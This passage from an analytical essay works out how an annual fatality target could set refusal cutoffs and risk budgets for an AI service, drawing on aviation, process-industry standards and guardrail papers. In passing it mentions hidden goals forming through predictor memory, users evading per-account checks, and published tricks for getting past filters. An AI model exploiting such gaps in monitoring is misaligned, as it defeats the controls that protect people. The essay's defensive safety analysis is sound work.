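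Anthropic already asks its models to do an informal version of this. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users had sent the same message, since deciding how to respond is more like setting a policy than making a single choice. It says that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking intend harm, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high.

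The arithmetic supports such a wide range. If one in a million people who receive an answer would use it to kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is 0.01 deaths per answer. An answer with a one-in-100 chance of causing a single death has the same expected harm. The constitution gives no figures for benefit and leaves the weighing to the model's judgement. It also has hard constraints, such as never helping to create biological weapons, that no benefit can outweigh.

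Ranking by benefit can be unfair, because the person who benefits may not be the one who bears the risk. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) discuss this in *RADE*, which sets out a framework for deciding when a language-model system should answer, check its answer or pass the case to a person. They point out that benefit measured in money tends to follow what people are willing to pay, so a system that maximised it could be safer for rich customers than for poor ones. They accept differences in speed or convenience but not in safety, and want limits on severe harm to hold "for low-value and high-value requests alike".

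An operator could still use the ranking to decide which answers to release, as long as no group's risk exceeded the annual target. Benefit would have to mean how much the answer helps people, not how much they pay. That is hard to measure, so a uniform cutoff may be the better choice, particularly for answers of the same general kind.

### A fixed budget or a price

So far the operator has had to keep deaths within a fixed limit. The alternative is to put a price on each death and refuse an answer if its expected harm, at that price, exceeds its benefit. Franc and colleagues trace this approach to a 1970 paper by Chow, in which the cutoff equals the cost of declining to answer.

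With a price, the operator can calculate a cutoff without knowing f. If an answer is worth 10p and preventing a death is worth £1.65 million, the figure from the withdrawn British guidance, the cutoff is about 6 in 100 million. In the four-group example, the system then refuses 101 million answers, and 11 deaths remain. The number of deaths stays at 11 when the one-in-100,000 group grows tenfold, because the system refuses that whole group anyway.

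But a price doesn't limit the total number of deaths. If a trillion answers each had a harm probability of 5 in 100 million, the system would release them all and cause 50,000 deaths a year, more than six times the budget. A fixed budget would prevent this, but it can allow answers whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. In the original example, it lets the system release answers with a harm probability of one in 100,000. At the same price, each of these does £16.50 of expected harm for 10p of benefit.

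The RADE framework uses both methods for different kinds of harm. Abbas and colleagues put a price on failures that can defensibly be measured in a common unit, such as a refund issued by mistake. They multiply the probability of each failure by the loss it causes, add the costs of running the system, retrying and human review, and subtract the total from the value the system delivers. For severe failures, such as a serious clinical error, they instead set a maximum probability per request, which cannot be exceeded in exchange for more value. They treat harm to people who did not accept the risk as severe by default, which would presumably include the death of a bystander.

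An annual target fits this second category, as a limit that no amount of benefit can override. RADE's limits apply to the average request, so a limit derived from an annual target would be the allowed average. Abbas and colleagues would also apply the limit to each affected group separately. They don't specify values for the limits, and they say operators should not choose them alone, because looser limits make more deployments look acceptable.

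Because the framework leaves severe harms out of the price calculation, its score does not improve when a system already within its limit reduces those harms further. If the budget is 8,000 deaths, a system that causes 1,011 gets the same score as one that causes 7,999, other things being equal. The British approach avoids this problem by combining an upper limit with the ALARP duty.

An operator could do something similar by calculating one cutoff from the budget and another from the price, then using whichever is lower. In the four-group example, the price gives the lower cutoff. If refusals had to continue until their cost was ten times their benefit, the price cutoff would fall to about 6 in a billion, slightly below the allowed average. Ten is the highest ratio that the guidance mentions.

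### Errors in the estimates

All these calculations assume the operator knows the true harm probabilities. In practice, the system compares a predictor's estimate with the cutoff, so it will release some answers whose true risk is above the cutoff and refuse some whose true risk is below it.

Inspectors who test products against a legal limit have the same difficulty. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains that the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% when a measurement falls very close to the limit. The total number of wrong decisions depends on how accurate the measurements are and how many items lie near the limit. For AI answers, f therefore affects both the choice of cutoff and the damage done by estimation error.

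Suppose the predictor's errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. About a third of its estimates are then off by more than a factor of ten. The next table applies these errors to the original four groups. Without errors, all three cutoffs would give 1,011 deaths and one million refusals.

| Cutoff | Expected deaths with errors | Refusals with errors |
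|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,010 | 0.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,575 | 3.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,080 | 16.9 million |

At a cutoff of one in 100, half of the most dangerous answers get through, which adds about 5,000 deaths. At one in 1,000, 16% of them still get through, and most refusals are now of answers 100 times safer than the cutoff. All three totals stay within the budget of 8,000, but only because the error-free calculation left so much of it unused.

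The usual remedy in metrology is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the stricter limit that inspectors apply. According to OIML, a margin of twice the standard uncertainty keeps the chance of wrongly accepting an item to 2.3% or less if the errors are normally distributed. If an AI system is meant to refuse answers at a fatality risk of one in 100, this margin would lower its cutoff to one in 10,000 under the errors assumed here. Compared with a cutoff of one in 1,000, this would prevent about 1,500 deaths but add nearly 14 million refusals, or roughly 9,200 per death prevented.

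Uniform errors are easier to correct. If every estimate were ten times too low, a cutoff of one in 1,000 would work as if it were one in 100, and the operator could fix this by multiplying the estimates by ten. More generally, the operator needs a calibrated predictor, which means that of all the answers it rates at one in 1,000, about one in 1,000 causes harm. The operator can then put the estimates straight into the formula and get the right number of expected deaths, because some released answers will be more dangerous than estimated and others safer, and the differences cancel out on average. The Bayesian predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose is meant to produce calibrated estimates, although small probabilities are very hard to check.

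Choosing the cutoff from a limited sample introduces another error. Zhou and Wang tested simply taking the highest cutoff at which the observed error rate is within the budget. With 200 cases to set the cutoff and a budget of 5%, this method exceeded the budget in 49–73% of simulated trials. One reason is that it tends to select cutoffs below which the sample happened to contain few errors.

A stricter rule can make a system refuse many more cases. Zhou and Wang calculated a separate cutoff for each group and used the lowest. In their simulations of changing groups, this reduced violations to between 0 and 7% for the methods with a statistical margin, but in one setting it also reduced the share of cases the system accepted from 62% to 2%.

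Even perfect calibration is not enough if the predictor ranks answers in the wrong order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists such ranking errors among the main reasons real refusal rules fall short of the ideal. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) includes a proof that rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot close the gap. In the extreme case, a predictor might rate every answer in the four-group example at the average risk of 11 in a billion. It would be calibrated, but it would give a spelling correction and a recipe for poison the same score, so the operator could meet the budget only by refusing answers at random.

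## Answers that cause harm together, and budgets for a whole deployment

Even with accurate estimates, a refusal cutoff applies to one answer at a time, while the annual target applies to everything a system releases. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by researchers at LawZero and several universities, therefore uses two thresholds. The designers choose a harmful event, H, which either happens or doesn't. The per-answer threshold, α, limits how much releasing an answer may raise the risk of H, compared with withholding it. The system threshold, A_safe, limits how much the whole deployment may raise that risk, compared with a system that never answers.

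Both thresholds are in log-odds. If H has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105, whatever they were before. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would add α or more to the log-odds of H.

Suppose α is 0.01 and H has a 1% chance of happening anyway. A thousand releases that each add 0.009 would all pass, but together they would add 9 and raise the chance of H to about 99%. *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges in general terms that "many locally acceptable releases could in principle compose into a larger trajectory-level effect". So even if the predictor is perfectly honest, developers must separately check or assume that the whole deployment stays below A_safe. They must also establish how the changes from single answers combine.

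If the deployment has a fixed length, such a link would let developers divide A_safe among the releases. The paper mentions doing this with a fixed threshold for each release or with an online budget, which tracks the risk used so far. It leaves the details of running totals, resets after each episode and changing values of α to future work, and gives no number for either threshold.

An older experiment shows how much the link matters. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) simulated an agent that repeatedly chose between actions, some of which could kill it. Over 10,000 episodes, a "cheating" guardrail that used the true probability of harm allowed almost no deaths when the cutoff was low enough, but with a cutoff of 0.1 the agent often died. This is expected, since 20 actions with a 9% chance of death each are fatal 85% of the time.

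The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded deployment would exceed A_safe, but only for harms that require many coordinated errors. It excludes misuse by people, such as building a weapon with an AI's help, and honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Those examples are two of the most obvious ways for an answer to kill someone. Designers could still include such deaths in H, so that the guardrail checks for them, but the theorem wouldn't show that the resulting system met an annual target.

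### The annual target in log-odds

*Safety from Honesty* doesn't convert fatality targets into its units, so the figures in this part are new calculations. The same increase in probability can be a large or tiny change in log-odds, depending on how likely the event already was.

| Background probability of H | Log-odds added by an extra one in a million | Probability added by 0.1 of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
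| 50% | 0.000004 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1 in 1,100 | 0.0011 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in a million | 0.69 | 1 in 9.5 million |

If H is the death this year of one particular person whose background risk is the typical 1%, the annual target corresponds to an A_safe of about 0.0001. For the 20-year-old man in HSE's example, whose background risk was 1 in 1,100, it corresponds to 0.0011. A developer who applied 0.0001 to everyone would hold the young man's added risk to about one in 11 million, which is about 11 times stricter than the target. A regulator might like that stricter limit, but it doesn't follow from the annual target, which limits added probability.

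H could instead be a disaster with a background probability of 1%. An A_safe of 0.1 would then let the deployment raise that probability by about 0.1 percentage points. Splitting A_safe evenly over a trillion answers leaves 10⁻¹³ of log-odds for each. The right A_safe depends on how many people the disaster would kill. The 8,000 expected deaths a year in the illustrative case would allow an increase of 0.8 percentage points, or about 0.6 in log-odds, for a disaster that kills a million people. For one that kills everyone, they would allow an increase of one in a million, or about 0.0001 in log-odds.

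H cannot be "somebody dies this year", because that is certain to happen whatever the AI does. A certain event has infinite log-odds, so *Safety from Honesty* keeps every probability at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Both probabilities of "somebody dies" would be set to the same value, the difference would be zero, and the guardrail would release every answer.

The event "an AI answer kills somebody this year" is a little better, since a system that never answers can't cause it. But a yes-or-no event is a poor way to express a limit on the number of deaths. If the fixed distance is one in a trillion and deaths are independent, a deployment with 30 expected deaths gets the same score as one with 8,000, because in both cases the chance of at least one death is too close to certainty for the score to differ.

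This leaves the death of a specified or randomly chosen person. For a user with 1,000 answers a year and a 1% background risk, each answer may add at most 10⁻⁷ to the log-odds of that user's death. For a bystander whom any of a trillion answers might harm, the limit is 10⁻¹⁶. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can't register a change of 10⁻¹⁶ here, because the numbers it can store near the log-odds of a 1% risk are about 10⁻¹⁵ apart. A guardrail that computed the log-odds with and without the answer and subtracted them would get zero or a rounding error. It would have to estimate the difference directly or count expected deaths instead.

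### When risks can be added

Expected deaths can be added across answers even if the harmful events are connected, but only if each answer's figure accounts for what the system has already released. For example, suppose a million people each receive answer A and then answer B. In the first case, neither answer does anything alone, but anyone who has both has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a death. In the second, either answer alone creates that chance, and having both adds nothing. The true total is 1,000 expected deaths in both cases. The table shows the total an operator would get from three ways of rating the answers.

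| How the operator rates each answer | Both answers needed | Either answer enough |
|---|---|---|
| As if it were the only answer | 0 | 2,000 |
| Given what the person already has, and assuming no later answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With all other releases unchanged | 2,000 | 0 |

Only the second method gives the right total both times. It charges each answer the expected deaths after its release minus the expected deaths before it. When the operator adds up the charges, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the difference in expected deaths between the whole deployment and no deployment. Changes in log-odds also cancel this way along one known sequence of answers. But nobody knows the sequence in advance, and averaging over the possible sequences works for expected deaths but not for log-odds.

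The third method is close to the one in *Safety from Honesty*, which compares releasing an answer with withholding it while "leaving the deployment rule for all other queries unchanged". Taken literally, this is a problem when either of two answers, A or B, is enough to cause the harm. If the system would release B anyway, withholding A prevents nothing, so A passes, and B passes for the same reason. The same could happen when a user rephrases a refused question. If the system would answer the rephrased version, refusing the original prevents little harm, so the guardrail could pass every version. A_safe avoids this flaw because its baseline is a system that never answers. This is one reason the link between the two thresholds needs a proof and can't just be a sum.

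Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves a version of the cancellation for insurance. Chen proposes charging an AI agent for each action's risk relative to a safe default that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. Within one account, the charge for an action is Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E), where E is the exposure so far, ΔE is what the action adds, and Φ converts exposure into a total charge. The charges sum to the final value of Φ minus its starting value, so an agent can't pay less by splitting a large action into small ones.

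The proof requires the account's record to contain everything in its past that affects the loss. Chen notes that someone could still get around it by opening new sessions, using several companies or acting through intermediaries. All three have obvious equivalents for people who use AI services.

The rules are different for the probability that at least one harmful event occurs. If each of ten steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 10% if failures never coincide, 9.6% if they are independent and 1% if they always coincide. The sum of the probabilities is therefore an upper limit, called the union bound. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses this bound to extend a guarantee for single steps to a whole episode of an agent's work. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) divides an error budget among the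 steps of an AI security system and proves that the total risk is lower when steps tend to fail together.

The same tendency is harmful in a system that relies on backups. Two filters that each miss one in 100 dangerous answers would both miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but one in 100 if they always missed the same ones.

*CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI risk, limits total risk to the sum of the component budgets plus an allowance for interactions. It warns that in complex systems developers may have to estimate the allowance and can't assume it is small. When the harm requires both answers and the operator rates each one alone, the component risks add up to zero and the interaction accounts for all 1,000 deaths.

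### What a filter needs to remember

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a method for choosing which tools an AI agent may use, with a penalty of 0, 1 or 4 for low-, medium- or high-risk tools. It includes the caveat that a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination, which ratings for single tools can't capture.

The obvious remedy is to give the filter a record of what the user has already received. In the example where both answers are needed, A would still pass, but B would then have a harm probability of one in 1,000, and a cutoff at that level would block it. *Safety from Honesty* allows the guardrail's input to include past queries but doesn't require it.

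In the original Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to answer each query with no memory of earlier ones, so that identical queries give the same result. They see persistent memory as one of the things that could let a predictor develop hidden goals. In the later paper, the predictor still has no memory, but the ordinary code around it could keep a record and include it in each query. Identical inputs would still give identical estimates, but the predictor would receive more information about its own situation. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent could use such information to rebuild a memory.

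A record also can't include what the user learned elsewhere, such as from another company's AI or through a second account. The filter can then at best use an average. If one in 100 people who ask for B already has A, B's harm probability is one in 100,000 for every person who asks. This gives the right total, but the filter has to treat the 99 harmless people the same as the dangerous one.

### Dividing a budget in advance

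The simplest way to stay within a total risk budget is to set a fixed threshold for each answer. If the operator divides the budget equally, that threshold is the average risk allowed per answer. Most answers carry less risk than this, but their unused share isn't passed on to riskier answers, so the system refuses more answers than the budget requires.

The shares don't have to be equal. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a controller whose threshold changes from step to step. It proves that the total cost stays within the budget if the thresholds add up to no more than the budget, apart from a small stated tolerance. An operator could therefore allow more risk per answer in quiet months and less in busy ones. The proof assumes that the controller always has a fallback action with a cost below the current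 threshold. For an AI service, the fallback would be a refusal, which isn't always harmless.

Resetting the budget with each conversation is riskier. Suppose an operator allows each conversation a millionth of an expected death. If a trillion answers make up 100 billion conversations, these budgets allow 100,000 expected deaths a year, more than 12 times the annual total. Monthly budgets don't have this problem as long as the 12 of them add up to the annual one.

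### Spending a budget as answers go out

With an online budget, the system subtracts each answer's estimated harm from the budget and refuses any answer whose estimated harm is more than the budget has left. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies such a check to agents. A step goes ahead if it would use no more than the remaining budget, and the work stops once the budget is used up. If a step would use more, the system rejects it and looks for an alternative. Chen proves that if, with probability at least 1−δ, every risk estimate is at least as high as the true risk, then the total risk of the permitted actions stays within the starting budget with the same probability.

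Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, compared checks on single orders with a shared budget in a simulated company where 50 AI agents buy supplies. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, and the company tolerates losses of up to $250,000 in a trading day. When a price alert gave all the agents the same reason to buy, the checks on single orders approved every purchase, and the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The checks were adequate with ten agents, but with 1,000 agents and the same limit, losses reached 48 times the limit. The shared budget kept losses to about half the limit for every number of agents tested.

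The failure in these simulated purchases occurred because no single order was too large and no check included the running total. An AI service has the same problem if its traffic grows while its cutoff stays the same, although the numbers from the purchases don't carry over to deaths from AI answers.

Mohammadi also shows how an online budget fails. When the charges were half their correct size, the company went over its limit in 32% of runs, with no sign of this in the accounts. When the alert also made losses harder to recover, charges that assumed independent losses failed in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the system detected the burst almost at once. A delay of a tenth of the burst's length still led to failure in 39% of runs, and a delay twice as long made the correction useless. A newly discovered way around a safeguard could produce a similar burst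 in AI answers, as thousands of people try it on the same day.

Waiting for actual losses worked worse than deducting estimated losses from the budget in advance. A mechanism that stopped all purchases once losses reached the limit allowed losses of 2.2 times the limit when reports of them arrived late. Deaths caused by AI answers might take months to come to light, if anyone connected them to the answers at all, so an operator would have to budget with estimates.

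### January and December

In the four-group example, the unfiltered system causes 11,011 expected deaths over a year of steady traffic. If the operator used an online budget of 8,000 deaths without a cutoff, the budget would run out in late September. The system would then have to refuse every question until the new year, about 270 billion questions, since even a spelling correction carries a tiny risk. The cutoff of one in 1,000 resulted in far fewer expected deaths with a million refusals.

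The budget is more useful as a check on a cutoff. Suppose the group of answers with a one-in-100,000 risk grows tenfold, as in the earlier variation, without the operator knowing. By the end of January, the account would show about 850 expected deaths, when the operator had planned for 86. That leaves 11 months to lower the cutoff. If the operator did nothing, it would run out of budget in mid-October.

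The yearly total is safe either way, provided the estimates are right. But someone who asks about a medicine in January gets an answer, while someone who asks the same question in December doesn't, even though the risk and benefit are the same. The second person is refused only because of what other people asked earlier in the year.

Mohammadi found the same pattern on a smaller scale. The shared budget let through all the routine orders before the burst, but once the burst had used it up, later orders had to wait for the next period. When one group of agents misbehaved, giving each group its own budget raised the share of an innocent group's orders that went through from 48% to 89%. Without separate budgets, hostile users could deliberately use up an AI service's budget and deny answers to everyone else.

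An operator can reduce the unfairness by forecasting the year's questions, setting one cutoff that should last all year, and keeping part of the budget in reserve. The more accurate the forecast, the less the cutoff has to change. This approach requires the distribution of harm probabilities, which an online budget seemed to make unnecessary.

Since the annual target protects individuals, the operator could also keep an account for each user alongside the worldwide one. Ray gives a similar rule that caps the total payments an assistant may send to any one recipient in a day. That cap is easy to enforce because the software has the exact amount of each payment, while an AI service would have only estimates of risk.

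Personal accounts would also have harsh effects. The patient in the earlier example asks 50 questions a year about medicines, each with a risk of one in ten million. An annual budget of one in a million would run out after ten questions, in mid-March. The system would then refuse the other 40, even if the answers were far more likely to help the patient than to harm them.

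## How aviation, industry, water supply and rocket launches convert their targets

Engineers in several industries have long converted limits on accidents into limits for smaller units, such as an hour of flight or one use of a safety valve. The allowed average for AI answers comes from the same kind of division, but engineers can usually measure the numbers they divide by.

### Aircraft systems

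The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises manufacturers that a failure that would normally destroy an airliner should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this number to the British regulators who certified Concorde.

In the 1960s, those regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. To check this directly, a manufacturer would have had to add up the probabilities of all hazards, which the regulators found impractical. They instead set a limit for each catastrophic failure condition, which is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all its flight controls, caused by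 one or more failures. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of these conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

This derivation starts from the accident rate at the time and doesn't use an annual target for individual risk. Comparing it with HSE's bands takes a new calculation, which assumes that a severe accident kills everyone on board. At one accident per million hours, a passenger reaches a risk of one in a million after a single hour of flying. A passenger who flies 50 hours a year has a yearly risk of 50 in a million, of which aircraft systems contribute 5. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year has a yearly risk of 800 in a million, just under HSE's upper limit for workers.

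An AI developer could copy the last step. Suppose AI answers can cause deaths in 100 ways, such as by giving the wrong dose of a medicine or explaining how to make a poison. Splitting the 8,000 deaths a year in the illustrative case equally would allow 80 deaths a year from each.

The result depends heavily on the number of failure conditions. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each at its limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, ten times the intended rate. Manufacturers can at least go through an aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each failed, but a system that answers questions on any subject has no comparable list of functions.

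Koessler and colleagues quote the aviation figure as a limit on "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing". A reader could easily mistake this figure for the limit on the whole aircraft, which is 100 times looser.

The FAA says its probability limits for failure conditions are not goals for the accident rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years flies 90 million hours. One failure condition at its limit of one in a billion per flight hour would cause 0.09 accidents over that time, which fits the FAA's description of such a failure as one that nobody expects to see in the life of all aircraft of the type. A hundred such conditions, each at its limit, would cause nine accidents.

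A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. With rare exceptions, the design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A refusal filter working alone would break this rule, because one misjudged answer could cause a disaster. Applied to AI, the rule would require a second safeguard of a different kind, such as controls on the sale of dangerous materials.

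The aviation limits also depend on severity. A failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the crew has a limit of about one in 10 million per hour, which is 100 times looser than the limit for a failure that would kill many. If the first killed two people and the second 200, both limits would allow the same number of expected deaths per hour. The scale has only a few steps, but it roughly follows the rule that a refusal cutoff should be inversely proportional to the number of people the harm would kill.

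Another FAA rule stops manufacturers from averaging a risk over hours when the failure can't happen. If a failure can happen only during landing, the manufacturer has to compare its probability per flight with the hourly limit. For example, a hypothetical landing failure with a probability of 5 in a billion per flight would average 0.5 in a billion per hour over a ten-hour flight. That average would meet the limit, but the failure exceeds it under the FAA's method.

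For AI, suppose that a billion of the trillion answers concern medicines, with a mean risk of one death per million answers. They would cause 1,000 deaths a year. The average over all answers would be one death per billion, well within the allowed 8 per billion, but the average over the medicine answers alone would be 125 times the allowed level. Holding every topic to the allowed average would be stricter than the risk budget requires, but reporting the figure for each topic would show a regulator which topics carried the most risk.

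### What the aviation numbers leave out

The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to errors by pilots and mechanics. The analysis assumes that the crew will respond correctly if a warning is clear and the workload is reasonable. This is a serious gap in the analogy with AI, because a person usually decides to take the wrong dose or use the poison between an answer and a death. A conversion that left out human behaviour would therefore omit most of what determines the probability of harm.

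The FAA publishes probabilities for conditions outside the aircraft that manufacturers may use without further justification. It gives ordinary icing conditions a probability of 1 and icing from unusually large droplets a probability of one in 100 per flight hour. Manufacturers must justify any probability below 1 for conditions without an accepted figure.

A similar table for AI might list the share of people asking about a poison who intend to use it on someone. 100% would be a poor default for that share, because a filter that assumed every user was a poisoner would have to refuse ordinary questions about bleach. Engineers can assume ice on every flight because they can build an aircraft that copes with it.

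### Safety functions in chemical plants

A chemical plant might have an automatic valve that opens if the pressure gets too high. Each time the pressure reaches that level, it places a "demand" on the valve, and an accident follows only if the valve fails. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standard for such safety functions, IEC 61508. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reprints the IEC's explanation of the basic relation, in which the rate of accidents equals the rate of demands multiplied by the average probability of failure on demand. Rearranged, this gives

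allowed failure probability per demand = tolerable accidents per year / demands per year

If the plant is allowed one accident in 10,000 years and the pressure gets too high once every ten years, the valve is allowed to fail once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

Starting from an annual target for one person takes a few more steps. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that limits on individual risk cover all the hazards a person faces, so engineers must adapt them before applying them to a single type of accident. The table adapts such a limit for an imaginary neighbour of a chemical plant, then follows the same steps for AI. All its inputs are invented except the annual target and the world population.

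| Step | Chemical plant | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the annual target | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Divide by the number of ways the person could die | 10 types of accident: 1 in 10 million each | 100 kinds of harmful answer: 1 in 100 million each |
| Divide by the chance that one such event kills this person | 1 in 100: one accident in 100,000 years | 1 in 8 billion: 80 harmful events a year |
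| Divide by the events a year that would happen without the safeguard | One every ten years: the valve may fail on 1 demand in 10,000 | 10,000 a year: the filter may miss 8 in 1,000 |

This is probably the closest existing model for the whole conversion, but it produces a miss rate for the filter rather than a refusal cutoff. A lower cutoff makes the filter miss less, so an operator could keep lowering the cutoff until the filter let through no more than 8 in 1,000 of the answers that would lead to a death. This would require knowing how many such answers there are in a year and being able to recognise them in a test.

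People often get the conversion wrong, even in an industry that has used these methods for years. Stanley and colleagues, consultants who review such studies, list mistakes they have met in practice. One is to reason that if a risk of one in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit must be one in a million when ten people are exposed. This confuses one person's risk with a whole group's, and the "per plant-year" wording can cause the same confusion.

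They also describe how a target that is too lenient leaves a plant without enough protection, while one that is too strict makes the operator pay for an elaborate safety system it doesn't need. For AI, a target that is too strict would lead to needless refusals.

### Limits on what one safeguard can claim

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) does not let an operator rely on a single safety system for a target below one failure in 100,000 demands. The IEC took this limit to represent what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

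An AI filter could reach this floor if the harm were severe enough. Suppose that answering every request for help with a weapon would lead to one attack a year that killed a million people. A limit of 80 expected deaths a year would let the filter miss 8 in 100,000 of these requests, which is just within the range the IEC allows. A limit of 8 a year would let it miss only 8 in a million, which is below the floor, so the operator would need a second safeguard.

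As with any pair of filters, the two safeguards would have to fail independently. The IEC's explanation adds that the safety function must also be independent of the equipment that creates the demands. If one power cut both raises the pressure and disables the valve, the basic relation underestimates the accident rate.

Many AI systems could violate this condition. Suppose a model recommends two medicines to a user because it wrongly classifies the combination as safe. A filter built from a copy of the same model would probably make the same error. The filter might miss one in 1,000 dangerous answers in general, but it could miss nearly all of the dangerous answers that this model produces.

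The IEC's numbers are also hard to apply to an AI filter because a filter's misjudgements are mostly systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers can measure how fast valves and sensors wear out, but the IEC says that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. It lets operators claim that they have met the target anyway if they have followed all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults. A claim of one in 100,000 for a filter would therefore rest on the quality of the development process, and the standard's requirements draw on practical experience in industry that AI developers do not yet have with filters.

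### Failures per demand or failures per hour

The IEC uses a second scale for safety functions that operate often. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes the rules in IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard. A function is low-demand if it is needed no more than once a year and high-demand if it is needed more often. A continuous function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. Low-demand functions have a limit per demand, and continuous functions have a limit per hour. The standard permits either limit for high-demand functions but gives no rule for choosing between them.

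The hourly scale makes sense for equipment that stays broken once it breaks. If demands on a valve are frequent, the next rise in pressure after it breaks soon causes an accident, and somebody then repairs the valve. The number of accidents therefore depends on how often the valve breaks and hardly at all on how often the pressure rises.

Lundteigen and colleagues show how much the choice matters with a vessel that collects gas on its way to a flare. An automatic system should open a valve if the pressure gets too high, and if it fails, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure. With a limit of one accident in 10,000 years and two demands a year, the automatic system may fail on 5 in 1,000 demands, and the operator has to test it about four times a year. With 20 demands a year, it may fail on only 5 in 10,000 and needs about 36 tests a year. If the accident limit were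 also ten times stricter, it would need 359 tests a year, which is unrealistic and would probably wear out the equipment. The hourly limit, by contrast, is the same for any number of demands.

One way an AI filter can fail is by misjudging particular questions. These failures increase with the number of dangerous questions, so the limit should be set per demand, meaning per dangerous question, even though demands arrive every minute. An hourly limit would not account for growth in traffic.

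A faulty update that disables the filter, or a published trick for getting past it, is more like a broken valve. But the first death would probably not reveal the fault, so the harm would continue. In the four-group example, the million most dangerous answers would cause 10,000 deaths a year if the system released them all, or about 27 a day. Two one-day breakdowns a year would therefore cause about 55 deaths, and two 30-day breakdowns would cause about 1,600. The operator needs to limit how long breakdowns last as well as how often they happen.

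The IEC's hourly numbers don't help set such a limit, because they apply to a single function in a single installation. The standard's least demanding level allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), while the illustrative risk budget for AI allows about 0.9 deaths per hour worldwide.

Testing is easier for AI in one respect: a filter doesn't wear out, so an operator could run a million test questions overnight. But the operator learns less from real demands, because usually nobody notices when a filter lets a dangerous answer through. In a plant, the operator can see whether the valve opened when the pressure rose, and Lundteigen and colleagues suggest counting each successful response as a test.

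### From a taxiing aircraft to a single image

The safeguards in the examples so far were hardware or assumed filters, but Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, carries out a similar conversion for a neural network. Aviation engineers don't normally assign software a failure probability. They reserve numerical targets for hardware and control software mistakes through the rigour of the development process. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that a trained network can have a meaningful failure probability, even though it always gives the same response to the same input. The probability is the share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, that the network gets wrong.

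The example is a system that warns pilots if they are about to taxi past a "No Entry" sign. A network looks for the sign in camera images of the scene ahead. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, a failure of the system counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment gave missed signs a share of 4 in 10,000 per flight, then halved it by assuming that an aircraft meets an average of two signs in a four-hour flight. The target for the network and the software around it is therefore 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

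As the aircraft approaches a sign, the system has time to examine 12 images. It confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability m, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ (from k = 7 to 12) C(12, k) · mᵏ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This equals 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires a miss probability of at most 0.1, which would give a failure rate of about 5 in 100,000.

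This result is useful because the developer can test it. Checking directly for a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 takes a very large number of taxi operations, but an error rate of one in ten can be detected quickly. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would be enough to estimate the network's error rate to within 0.012, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance that the estimate is off by more than that.

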